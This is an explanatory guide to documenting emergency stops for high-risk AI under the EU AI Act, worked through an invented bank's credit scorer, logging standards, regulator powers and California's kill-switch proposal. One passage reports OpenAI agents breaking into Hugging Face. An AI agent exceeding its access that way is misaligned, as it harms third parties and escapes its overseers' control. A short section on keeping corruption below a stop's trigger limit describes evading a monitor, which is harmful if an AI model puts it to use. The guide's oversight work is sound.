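A reader who has never seen the system should be able to learn from the technical file what each stop does, when staff use it, and how the provider knows that it works. Annex IV of the AI Act lists minimum contents but sets no order, and the relevant information falls under most of its nine points. A provider that works through them in turn will describe the stops in several places and may contradict itself. It is easier to write one chapter on stopping and add an index that gives the Annex IV point for each item.

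### What the chapter should contain

| Item | Why the file needs it | Annex IV point |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards each stop addresses | Shows which failures each stop should end, and which neither can | 5 |
| Architecture and dependencies | Shows what each stop needs in order to work, and what both share | 2(c), and 1(b) for outside programs |
| Scope | Shows whether a stop halts one function, one customer or everything | 3 |
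| Triggers and choice rule | Lets a reader check that staff can observe each trigger | 3, with the reasons under 2(e) |
| Authorised roles | Shows that the overseers can stop the system themselves | 2(e), and 2(h) for access controls |
| Declared stopping times | Gives each test a limit to pass or fail | 2(g) |
| Safe state | Defines when a stop is complete | 2(e) and 3 |
| Notification | Reaches people who may still be using the outputs | 3 |
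| Fallback process | Shows the cost of stopping and how long the provider expects it to be bearable | 5 |
| Restart | Prevents an early restart from repeating the harm | 3 |
| Test reports | Provide the evidence that the stops work | 2(g) |
| Known limits | Keep staff from relying on a stop in a case it does not cover | 3 |
| Version history | Connects each test to the system as it was that day | 1(a), 1(c) and 6 |

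Annex IV doesn't mention notification, fallback or restart, so a provider could fill in every point and still leave out all three. Point 3, which covers control of the system, is the closest fit for notification and restart. The fallback process belongs with the risk management system under point 5 because stopping the system creates new risks, such as leaving thousands of people waiting for a loan decision.

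The entry on hazards is most useful if it also lists the harms that neither stop can end. At the invented bank, these include refusal letters already mailed and spending limits the credit card program has already cut. Staff who look up one of these hazards will then know they need a different control.

Perez analyses stopping along four dimensions: what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Providers are most likely to forget to document the last of these. For the bank, the entry on roles should specify whether the manager can act on a loan officer's report of strange refusals alone or has to wait for an engineer's figures.

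Triggers need updating when the model changes, and point 2(f) offers a place to plan for this because it covers changes that the provider has decided on in advance. The bank's limit of 100 refusals in 300 decisions is about 5.8 standard deviations above the normal count of 60. The bank can put the rule itself in the file:

limit = 300p + 5.8 × √(300 × p × (1 − p))

Here p is the normal refusal rate. If a retrained model correctly refuses 25 percent of applicants instead of 20, the limit rises from 100 to about 118, and false alarms stay about as rare as before. If the file records the rule, a reviewer can tell whether staff recalculated the limit or raised it because they were tired of false alarms.

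A new limit calculated by a rule already in the file should not count as a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check a system must pass before it is sold or used) and that affects compliance or the system's purpose.

### A specimen entry

The entry below covers version 4.2 of the invented bank's scoring software with model 11. The bank last revised the entry on 1 December 2027. The dates, version numbers and test results are made up, and the other figures come from the earlier examples.

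| | Application-level stop | Infrastructure-level stop |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Stop scoring" on the review screen | "Shut down service" on a separately hosted page |
| Hazard | The model gives wrong scores, but the service still obeys commands | The service has hung or ignores the first stop |
| What it does | Changes the on/off setting, so each copy refuses new work | Sets the inference service to zero copies |
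| What it needs | Review screen, bank login, settings store, a responsive service | Separate login, shutdown program, the cloud platform's control plane |
| What both need | The manager on duty and the decision records | The manager on duty and the decision records |
| Scope | New applications | All copies of the inference service |
| Work in progress | Each copy finishes it, which takes about two seconds | Each copy has 30 seconds to finish before the platform ends it |
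| Who may use it | Manager on duty, or any loan officer if the manager does not answer within a minute | Manager on duty or platform engineer |
| Declared time, from command to last score | 15 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Confirmation of halt | 30 seconds without a new score in the decision records | The same |
| What keeps running | Letter program, nightly re-scoring job, credit card program | The same, and the application code |
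| Known limits | A copy that loses contact with the settings store can go on scoring for another minute | Fails while the cloud platform rejects commands, and erases the copies' memory |
| Latest test | 149 nightly tests, 5 July to 30 November 2027, all within 15 seconds | Test on a hung program, 12 November 2027, last score after 31 seconds |

The declared time for the infrastructure-level stop is 35 seconds because Kubernetes allows a program 30 seconds to exit, and the command also needs a moment to reach the machines. If the limit were exactly 30 seconds, the stop would fail its test whenever a program took the full 30 seconds to exit.

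The other items are the same for both stops:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice rule | Use the application-level stop first. Use the infrastructure-level stop if scores are still appearing 15 seconds after the command, if the review screen fails, or if the decision records freeze. If staff suspect a break-in, an engineer cuts the network connections and keeps the copies for inspection. |
| Safe state | Nobody receives a new score or a letter, every application is complete or in the queue, the bank has told applicants with doubtful decisions, and officers are deciding urgent cases. |
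| Notification | The system alerts the engineer on duty, the AI governance lead and the team that runs the credit card program. |
| Fallback process | Thirty officers decide 180 applications an hour. After eight hours about 27,000 applications are waiting, and the bank stops accepting new ones. |
| Restart | An engineer and a lending manager both approve. Engineers start the copies with the setting off, check the model version, and run the repaired model on the affected applications. The manager then turns scoring on for a tenth of new applications. |
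| Version history | The change log lists every release since version 1.0, with the stop tests that the bank ran on each. |

### The page an operator follows

Nobody can use those tables in an emergency. The manager needs a single page, written as instructions:

*If the scorer is going wrong*

*Act if the screen shows 100 or more refusals in the last 300 decisions, if officers reverse five refusals within an hour, or if anything else looks seriously wrong. You do not need permission or proof.*

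1. Press "Hold letters".
2. Press "Stop scoring". If the screen does not load or shows an error, press "Shut down service" instead.
3. Call the platform engineer. The number is at the bottom of this page.
4. Watch the decision records until 30 seconds have passed without a new score. If scores are still appearing 15 seconds after you pressed "Stop scoring", or if the clock on the records screen stops, press "Shut down service".
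5. Press "Stop nightly job". Otherwise the same model will re-score existing customers at midnight.
6. Ask the engineer to block all scores stored since the trouble began, so that the credit card program cannot use them.
7. Check that the number of letters sent has stopped rising. If it has not, tell the engineer.
8. Send urgent applications to the officers, starting with house purchases due this week.
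9. Write down what you saw and when.

*Do not restart scoring. An engineer and a lending manager must both approve that.*

The records screen needs a running clock because a frozen screen looks the same as a successful stop. The names in quotation marks must match the button labels, including after a screen redesign. The bank should also keep a printed copy of the manual at each manager's desk, since an outage that takes down the review screen may also take down the online version.

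The page leaves out the break-in case because a manager can't easily tell a break-in from an ordinary fault, and the engineer she calls in step 3 can decide whether to cut the network. The engineers need a separate page with the exact commands, including those that turn off automatic restarts.

### Dividing the material between three documents

Much of this material belongs in the instructions for use or in the deployer's procedures for its staff, rather than in the technical file. AESIA describes a similar division for oversight in general, where the provider supplies governance guides and the deployer adapts them to its own organisation.

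| Subject | Technical file | Instructions for use | Deployer's own procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the stop works | Components, settings and dependencies | What the button does and what keeps running | Which screens have the button |
| Triggers | How the provider derived the limit | The limit, and how to recalculate it for a different refusal rate | Who watches the screen on each shift |
| Roles | Which permissions the software can grant | What training and authority an overseer needs | Names, rota and telephone numbers |
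| Stopping times | Test reports | Declared times, and how to check them on site | Results of the deployer's own tests |
| Fallback process | How long the provider expects the system can stay off | How the system marks unscored applications | Number of officers and order of cases |
| Restart | Checks on a repaired model | Order of the steps | Who gives the two approvals |

When it is unclear where a detail belongs, the provider can consider what would make it out of date. A new software release changes the architecture, so the architecture goes in the technical file. A resignation changes the telephone list, so the list goes in the deployer's procedures. A bank that builds its own scorer writes all three documents, but it should still keep them separate so that it doesn't have to revise the technical file every time the rota changes.

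The deployer also needs a way to practise. AESIA suggests that the provider build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether staff notice them. It suggests limiting this mode to test environments, because on a live system it could cause real errors. The bank's unannounced exercise with fake refusals comes close to running such a test on a live system, so the file should explain how the bank keeps the fake refusals out of the decision records and the letters.

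### Stops that exist only on paper

When two organisations share a system, each can describe a stop accurately and the combination can still fail.

Suppose a software company sells a scorer that the bank runs on its own cloud account. The company's technical file describes an infrastructure-level stop, a command that sets the number of running copies to zero, and includes reports of successful tests on the company's own platform. At the bank, no employee has permission to run the command, and a configuration tool would restart any stopped copies after five seconds. The file is accurate for the company's platform, but the bank has only the application-level stop, even though its staff reasonably assume that the documented one is available to them.

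An emergency procedure can also call for a shutdown that the bank's staff cannot carry out. Suppose the company hosts the scorer for twenty banks, and this bank's procedure includes the instruction "If the button fails, shut down the service." Only the company can do that, and its support line opens at eight in the morning. If the button fails at one, the scorer handles another 25,200 applications before anyone answers the telephone. The bank should instead document a stop that its own staff can operate, such as blocking the connection between its application code and the scorer. This ends scoring for the bank's customers without affecting the other nineteen banks.

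Both gaps arise when documentation describes what a stop does but not who can operate it or on whose installation it has been tested. For each stop, the provider's file and the deployer's procedures should therefore name the same operator and agree on who notifies whom. DIN's table of contents for prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight, lists a clause on specifying "deployer-implemented notifications", so a provider may eventually have to set out which alerts the deployer must arrange.

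The provider can't test installations that do not exist yet, but it can write an acceptance test for each customer to run before first use. AESIA already assigns acceptance tests to the deployer. The bank would press both buttons on its own installation, time them, and check an hour later that nothing has restarted. The company collects the results through post-market monitoring, its system for tracking a product's performance after sale, which the file must describe under point 9. If three of the twenty banks report that the shutdown did not hold, the company knows that its file overstates what the stop does in practice.

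### Recording each use of a stop

Each time someone uses a stop, the bank should record who stopped what, when, why, and how many outputs the fault affected. The file contains the record format and explains where the entries come from. The bank keeps the records elsewhere so that the file doesn't change with every incident.

Here is the record for the earlier example, in which the model begins to refuse half of all applicants at noon:

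| Field | Example | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Lending manager on duty | Settings program, from her login |
| Mechanism and scope | Application-level stop, new applications | Settings program |
| Trigger | 150 refusals in the last 300 decisions, against a limit of 100 | Monitoring program |
| Fault noticed, decision to stop | 12:05:00, 12:07:00 | Manager |
| Letters held | 12:07:08 | Letter program |
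| Stop command | 12:07:18 | Settings program |
| Last score | 12:07:30 | Decision records |
| Confirmation of halt | 12:08:00 | Decision records |
| Time to confirmation | 42 seconds from the command, 8 minutes from the first wrong score | Engineer, afterwards |
| Outputs affected | 450 scores, no letters sent | Engineer, afterwards |
| Versions | Software 4.2, model 11, settings at 12:07 | Settings program |
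| Result | The first stop worked, and nobody used the second | Engineer, afterwards |

The manager can't fill in the last few fields because she doesn't know when the fault began. Engineers work that out later and may revise their answer. Suppose they find the next day that the model had been wrongly refusing self-employed applicants since 11:20. The number of scores to check rises from 450 to 2,850, and the letter program had already sent decisions based on 1,928 of them before the manager held the rest. Staff should add this as a dated correction and leave the original entry in place, so that readers can see how much the bank underestimated the fault at first.

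The bank should also record failed attempts to stop the system. If the manager presses the button and scoring continues, a record of that failure is more useful than records of a dozen successful stops, but the settings program may show only that the setting changed correctly. The draft European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18229-1, supports recording these failures because its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. To detect a failed stop, a program has to compare the stop command with the decision records and log an entry if scores are still arriving after 15 seconds.

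Drills need their own label because the bank's nightly test produces about 365 activations a year, and a few real ones would be hard to find among them. False alarms still belong in the main record because they show whether a trigger needs adjusting.

Sometimes an outside party stops the system. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and according to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A provider's records might show only that its agents had lost a connection. The record therefore needs a field for halts that nobody in the organisation ordered, and someone has to investigate each one. At the bank, the cause could simply be that the cloud company suspended an account over an unpaid bill.

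### What the logging standards add

Two draft standards explain how to meet Article 12's requirement for automatic event recording. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, describes logging for AI systems in general. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and adds the Act's requirements.

Neither standard is ready to use. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by 5 June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, while prEN 18229-1 had only just gone out for public comment. The European standard is forecast to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk rules bind credit scorers, and it will still need a citation in the Official Journal after that. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the first standard to reach that stage was EN 18286. A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet Article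 17, which covers quality management systems, but the presumption doesn't extend to logging or to the stops.

The drafts are still useful as checklists. The version of ISO/IEC 24970 that CEN-CENELEC circulated in late 2025 lists three sources of log entries: normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. It suggests that an entry include a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. Both people and programs may write entries, so the manager's note of what she saw could be logged as one.

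The same draft requires the technical documentation to justify the accuracy of timestamps, which matters for a stop with a 15-second limit. If the clock on the decision records runs five seconds ahead of the clock on the settings program, a stop that took 12 seconds appears to have taken 17 and fails. If it runs five seconds behind, a stop that took 18 seconds appears to have taken 13 and passes. The bank should state the largest difference it allows between its clocks, perhaps one second, and check the actual difference before each test.

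The documentation must also specify what happens when logging itself fails, for example because the memory for logs is full. An infrastructure-level stop can cause such a failure, because a program that Kubernetes ends by force cannot write a last entry and loses any entries it has not already sent elsewhere. The draft allows logging components outside the AI system, and the bank needs one to record stops.

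The international draft borrows terms for handing over control. A controller, such as a person, "engages" control by taking over a set of control points, such as switches, and "disengages" by releasing them. The bank's records could note such a handover when the manager calls the engineer. If both can use the shutdown button and neither knows who is in charge, one may restart a copy for inspection just as the other is confirming the halt. A line in the record such as "12:09, engineer takes control from manager" prevents that.

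Under the European draft, the provider must ask whether the harm in each hazardous situation is irreversible and, if it is, keep the logs until the harm can be identified and its source traced. A retention period of a few months would be too short for the bank, because someone it wrongly refused might take a more expensive loan elsewhere and learn of the fault only a year later. The draft also has a clause on privacy, and a list of wrongly refused applicants is sensitive. The activation record can hold application numbers instead of names, so that the bank can find the people without exposing them to everyone who reads the log.

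According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European draft also covers which events help the deployer monitor the system and what the instructions for use should contain. If a software company serves banks, these provisions could determine whether a bank can see the company's log entries about a stop. It would be sensible for the company to give each bank the entries for its own service without waiting for the standard.

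### What developers document today

There is little evidence on current practice, partly because technical files are not public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It draws on public documents and correspondence with developers to record 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used AI agents, including information on emergency stops.

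Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n had none, even though they carry out tasks autonomously. The other six are in neither group. On some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment, so a customer with one faulty agent would have to halt the others too.

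These figures describe documentation at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues did not test any agents, so some documented stops may not work, and some agents may have stops that are not documented. They invited every company to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The agents are also general-purpose products, not credit scorers, and their developers' public documentation is closer to instructions for use than to a technical file. The study is therefore better evidence of what customers can find out than of what providers know.

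For 12 of the 30 agents, the developer offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. A stop button is of little help to people who can't see what the agent is doing, because they won't know when to press it. Two browser agents, Browser Use's and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun.

HubSpot's Breeze shows how the gap between provider and deployer arises. Customers build their own agents from templates on HubSpot's platform, and by default a person has to approve each action. An agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run without approval, which is when a stop matters most. As Staufer and colleagues point out, the platform provider can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the model's behaviour. If neither documents a stop, each may assume the other has.

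### Common defects

Each emergency stop test report should give the date, the software version, where the test took place, the declared limit, the measured time and what the tester counted as confirmation. Undated reports are among the easiest defects to find, but a date alone is not enough. The statement "Emergency stop tested successfully, 12 November 2027" leaves out the software version, the environment and the time the stop took. If the bank released version 4.3 in December, nobody could tell from this statement whether the test still applied.

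A diagram can go out of date within a month. Suppose the bank's diagram shows four copies of the scorer in one region. In the spring, engineers add a standby copy in a second region to protect against outages, and nobody updates the file. In the next emergency, the manager shuts down the four copies in the diagram, and the application code switches to the fifth. The bank can catch such omissions by having a program list every running copy of the model each night and compare the list with the one in the file, so that staff can look into any difference the next morning.

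Some triggers sound precise, but managers cannot observe them. "Stop the system if the model becomes biased" requires a manager to detect bias by looking at individual applications. "Stop the system if there is significant drift" has the same problem, since drift, a gradual change in the model's data or results, appears only in statistics that somebody has to calculate. The provider can test a trigger by asking a manager to point to where she would see it on her usual screen. If she can't, the provider should either add the figure to the screen with a limit beside it or have software monitor the trigger.

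Technical files often give a stopping time without specifying when it starts and ends. "The system stops within 15 seconds" could mean 15 seconds from the first wrong score, from the manager's decision or from the command. At the bank, the figure would be off by more than seven minutes if measured from the first wrong score. An entry should specify both moments, for example "from the command to the last score in the decision records".

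Other defects appear only when someone compares documents. The file may call the control "Emergency halt" while the screen shows "Stop scoring". The instructions may send the manager to an engineer who left in the summer, or say that officers take over as a fallback but omit their number. The best way to find such mistakes is to have a manager who has never used the operator's page carry out a drill using only that page, and to treat any point where she has to ask a question as a defect in the page.

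## How do auditors and regulators use the documentation?

Providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, so the first person to check the technical file usually works for the organisation that wrote it. Outside bodies examine the file only for some products and biometric systems. The market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in each country, may ask for the file at any time once the system is on the market. The European Union's amendments of July 2026 changed who supervises some systems and how outside bodies assess products. They did not change Articles 18 to 21, 26, 73, 74, 78 and 83, which cover most of what happens after a system goes on the market.

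### The provider's own check

Under Article 43, providers of credit-scoring systems follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical file to judge whether the system complies, and checks that the design process and post-market monitoring match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. The procedure does not require anyone outside the organisation to see the application-level or infrastructure-level shutdown work.

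Annex VI does not require the assessor to be independent of the developers. People who built a stop tend to test it the way they meant it to work, so the hypothetical bank should have its internal auditors test it. They can sit at a manager's desk with the file open, press both buttons and note every difference between what the file describes and what happens.

The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If the bank removed its separate shutdown page, it would probably have to assess the scorer again, because the page is part of how it complies with Article 14.

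### Notified bodies

Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body. Their providers may assess their own systems (internal control) only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. No harmonised standard on human oversight exists yet, so a company selling face recognition would currently need a notified body.

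Medical devices, lifts and similar products go through the assessment in their own product law, which now has to cover the AI Act's requirements too. Under the parts of Annex VII that also apply, a notified body may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. For example, an assessor could cut the network connection of the insulin pump discussed earlier and check whether it switches to its stored background dose.

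Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may do this only if standards or common specifications cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The oversight standard is still missing, so this option is also unavailable for now.

Bodies already approved under product law may assess the AI requirements if that approval covered their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. An assessor with years of experience in pumps may know little about container platforms, so the file should explain terms such as "control plane".

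### What an authority can demand

The national authority that supervises the bank's finances will normally supervise its scorer too. The amendments gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with an exception for financial institutions. If an AI developer sold the bank a finished scorer built on the developer's own model, the AI Office would supervise the developer and the national authority would supervise the bank, and both could ask for accounts of the same stop. The AI Office can order a company to explain its system, and can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day the company refuses an inspection.

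Under Article 21, the provider must answer a national authority's reasoned request with all the documents needed to show conformity, in a language the authority easily understands. It must also give the authority access to the automatic logs it controls. If the bank runs a purchased scorer on its own cloud account, the software company may control no logs, and the authority has to ask the bank. Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where this is necessary for its work. The EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, allows unannounced inspections.

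An authority can read the source code only after showing that it needs the code to assess conformity, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. If an inspector doubts that the bank's copies suspend themselves after losing contact with the settings store, an engineer can disconnect the store while the inspector watches the decision records. If the copies behave differently on each attempt and the bank cannot explain why, the inspector has a good case for reading the code.

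Equality authorities and other bodies that protect fundamental rights may also use the file. Under the amended Article 77, they request it through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider if necessary. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone's rights were infringed, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

### Tracing one claim

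Suppose the inspector reads in the bank's instructions for use that "the system halts within 30 seconds". The specimen entry in the technical file declares 15 seconds for the application-level stop and 35 seconds for the infrastructure-level stop, both counted from the command to the last score. The 30-second claim is therefore true of the application-level stop but doubtful for the infrastructure-level stop. "The system halts" is also too broad, because the nightly re-scoring job keeps running after both stops.

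The inspector first checks the hazard entry on wrong refusals, which should explain why a 30-second shutdown is fast enough. A reasonable justification would be that, at one application a second, the delay exposes 30 more people, few compared with the 420 the model scores while the manager notices the fault and decides to act. If the entry has no such estimate, the bank may have kept the 30 seconds that Kubernetes gives a program to exit by default, without considering whether it protects applicants.

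The auditor next checks the design, which supports a figure of 12 seconds for the first stop. In the second stop, a hung program can use the full 30 seconds before the platform ends it, so the claim can fail no matter how many tests the bank has passed.

The test reports match the design, since the hung program produced its last score after 31 seconds. If the bank had filed only the 149 nightly tests of the application-level stop, the inspector would ask for evidence about the second stop. The inspector also checks that each report covers the software version now in use.

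The activation log records what happened in a real emergency. In the earlier example, the last score came well within 30 seconds of the command, but confirmation took 42 seconds, so a deployer who understood "halts" to mean a confirmed halt would think the claim had failed. A real stop in which the last score came 50 seconds after the command would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the nightly tests don't resemble real conditions and cast doubt on all 149 of them.

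The last record to check is the incident report, if the bank had to send one. Its times and numbers should match the log. If the report still gives 450 affected scores after the bank has corrected its log to 2,850, the authority has the wrong number. Under Article 99, supplying incorrect or misleading information to an authority can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

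The inspector can also start with a log entry and check whether the file covers it. If an engineer once stopped the scorer by deleting its database key, and no procedure mentions this, staff are relying on a control that the bank has neither documented nor tested.

The bank can easily correct the original sentence to read, "'Stop scoring' ends the scoring of new applications within 15 seconds of the command, and 'Shut down service' within 35. Neither stops the nightly job." Supplying the missing hazard estimate would take longer, because someone has to work out how much delay is acceptable.

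### Duties after a stop

For a false alarm, the bank only needs to make an entry in its own records. If it has reason to suspect a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26(5) obliges it to suspend use and inform others, as described earlier. The manager may already have stopped the scorer by then, but the bank should not restart it while that suspicion remains.

Article 26 (European Union, 2024) treats a bank's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the bank follows the governance rules in financial services law. The wording covers only "the monitoring obligation", so a bank shouldn't assume it is also excused from suspending use or informing the authority.

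Article 20 requires the provider to correct the system. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and tell the authority what was wrong and what it has done about it.

Serious incidents need a formal report. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Only the last is likely for a credit scorer. If a fault made the model refuse women more often, the bank would probably have breached equal-treatment law and would have to report it.

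It is harder to decide whether wrong refusals of self-employed applicants are reportable. EU equality law does not protect self-employment as such, though self-employed applicants may be disproportionately of one sex or ethnic origin. Data protection law protects a fundamental right and requires personal data to be accurate, so on a very broad reading almost any wrong score could be reportable. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidelines on serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and a provider should decide how it will interpret the reporting duty before an emergency.

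The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
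| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, one that harms people in at least two other member states. A software company whose faulty scorer serves banks in several countries could therefore have two days instead of 15 to report the fault. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which helps when the extent of a fault becomes clear only the next day.

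A bank that bought its scoring system must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a provider that does not answer within 24 hours counts as unreachable, and the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The bank can report properly only if it has its own record of the stop.

Freshfields adds that authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report. The bank's service would score 604,800 applicants in that time, so a regulator's intervention cannot replace the bank's own ability to stop the service.

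Article 73 also affects repairs. Before informing the authority, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Pressing a stop button would hardly count as an investigation, but overwriting the faulty model with a retrained one might. The bank should keep the faulty model and its settings unchanged, inform the authority, and work on a copy.

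A long shutdown may itself be reportable. Banks must report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on IT risk in finance, and a day without lending decisions could qualify even if the AI system had worked correctly.

### Keeping the evidence

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The provider and the deployer may delete logs much sooner. Articles 19 and 26 require them to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

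If the bank's scorer enters service in December 2027, the file must be kept until December 2037, but the logs of a stop in January 2028 could lawfully be deleted by August. An inspector in September would then find the declared times and the test reports but nothing about the real stop. Financial institutions keep both files and logs as part of the records required by financial services law, which may have to be kept longer. The bank can avoid the problem by keeping each activation record as long as the file and letting most of the logs expire.

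Under Article 83, an unavailable technical file is a formal breach in itself, as is a missing declaration of conformity or CE marking. The authority orders the provider to fix the breach and may set a deadline. If the breach continues, the authority must take proportionate measures to restrict or prohibit the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. A scoring system with excellent application-level and infrastructure-level shutdown could therefore be taken out of use because no one can produce its technical file.

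If the file exists but has no evidence about the stops, it does not meet Article 11's requirement to demonstrate compliance, and the provider risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Smaller companies again face the lower of the two figures.

### Does a documented stop give false comfort?

A well-written file may make people trust a system they should not be using. Ben Green made this criticism of human oversight in general in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Perez cites. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do.

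Much of this criticism concerns people who review an algorithm's advice case by case, which is harder than pressing a stop button. But the manager still has to notice that the model is wrong, and Green doubts that people can make that kind of judgement reliably. An inspector can't tell from the file alone whether she can.

The best answer is to test the stop in front of a witness who gains nothing from a pass. The witness chooses the moment, watches the manager respond to invented refusals during an ordinary shift, and reads the stopping time from the decision records. For the statistical reasons given earlier, one such test provides very little evidence about how often the stop fails, but it lets the witness check the bank's own reports. The witness could pick ten of the 149 nightly tests and look in the decision records for the pause in scoring. If a fifth of the reports were false, a sample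 of ten would include at least one false report about 90% of the time.

The objection still applies to credit scorers, because the Act does not require a witness. The authority may inspect the bank but doesn't have to do so before launch. The bank can hire an auditor, who may then want to keep the client. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Green proposes a stricter remedy than a witnessed test. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

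### Does a detailed file help attackers?

A complete file would be useful to an intruder because it lists who can shut down the bank's lending, what both stops depend on and when they fail. Article 78 requires authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it. These rules reduce the risk, but every extra copy is still another place from which the file could be stolen.

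Some of the material becomes public anyway. The EU database publishes the instructions for use of most Annex III systems, except in law enforcement, migration and asylum, and the instructions must describe the oversight measures. The provider therefore has to decide what to put in which document:

- The public instructions can state what each stop halts, how long it takes and what training its users need.
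- The technical file, which only the provider, assessors and authorities see, can hold the dependencies, network details and test reports.
- Passwords and keys belong in neither. The file needs to record only where the bank keeps them and who has access.

It is hard to decide where to document shutdown triggers, because an attacker who knows the limit could corrupt the model slowly enough to stay below it, or more easily set off a false alarm. A software company can publish the method for calculating the limit and let each bank keep its own number private. Known weaknesses, such as a copy that keeps scoring for a minute after losing contact, could go to customers in a confidential supplement. It is unclear whether that supplement would count as part of the instructions and so belong in the public database.

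The bank should not rely much on secrecy to protect the stop. Cryptographers design systems assuming that an opponent knows everything except the key, and the bank can do the same. If someone can defeat the stop just by knowing how often the service reads its on/off setting, the bank needs better access controls. Hiding the stop's limits from the manager would do more harm than disclosing them, since she might rely on the stop in a case it doesn't cover.

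### California's proposal for continuing verification

California is considering regular outside checks on emergency stops, but only for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that told a state agency to convene experts and recommend changes to the law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that one aim was a "kill switch" whose effectiveness an independent verification organisation would check on an ongoing basis. The organisation would also work inside the companies' laboratories.

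The order did not itself require anyone to install a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation, new safety regulations* (2026) points out. It gave the experts until 16 November and sped up two laws that Newsom had signed a week earlier. One creates a framework for the verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

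The recommendations go further than the order. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists verified protocols for shutting down models and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters reports that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would license the verification organisations and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. The experts also suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting companies hire their own auditors, which would remove much of the pressure Saurous described.

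UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control to order a shutdown. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After every order, the state's emergency services office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

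This would settle who may order a stop, on what evidence, and when it ends. Perez found that few laws do so. He also proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at each place where someone can halt it, and a right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence needed to justify a stop. The Californian plan comes close to providing that right, since verification organisations would have to give regulators unredacted findings. A shutdown demonstration shows only that a company can switch off the copies it runs, not copies that someone has stolen or that run on another organisation's computers.

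The recommendations are not binding, and the state cannot order such a shutdown unless the legislature gives it that power. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and any that pass next year will go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.
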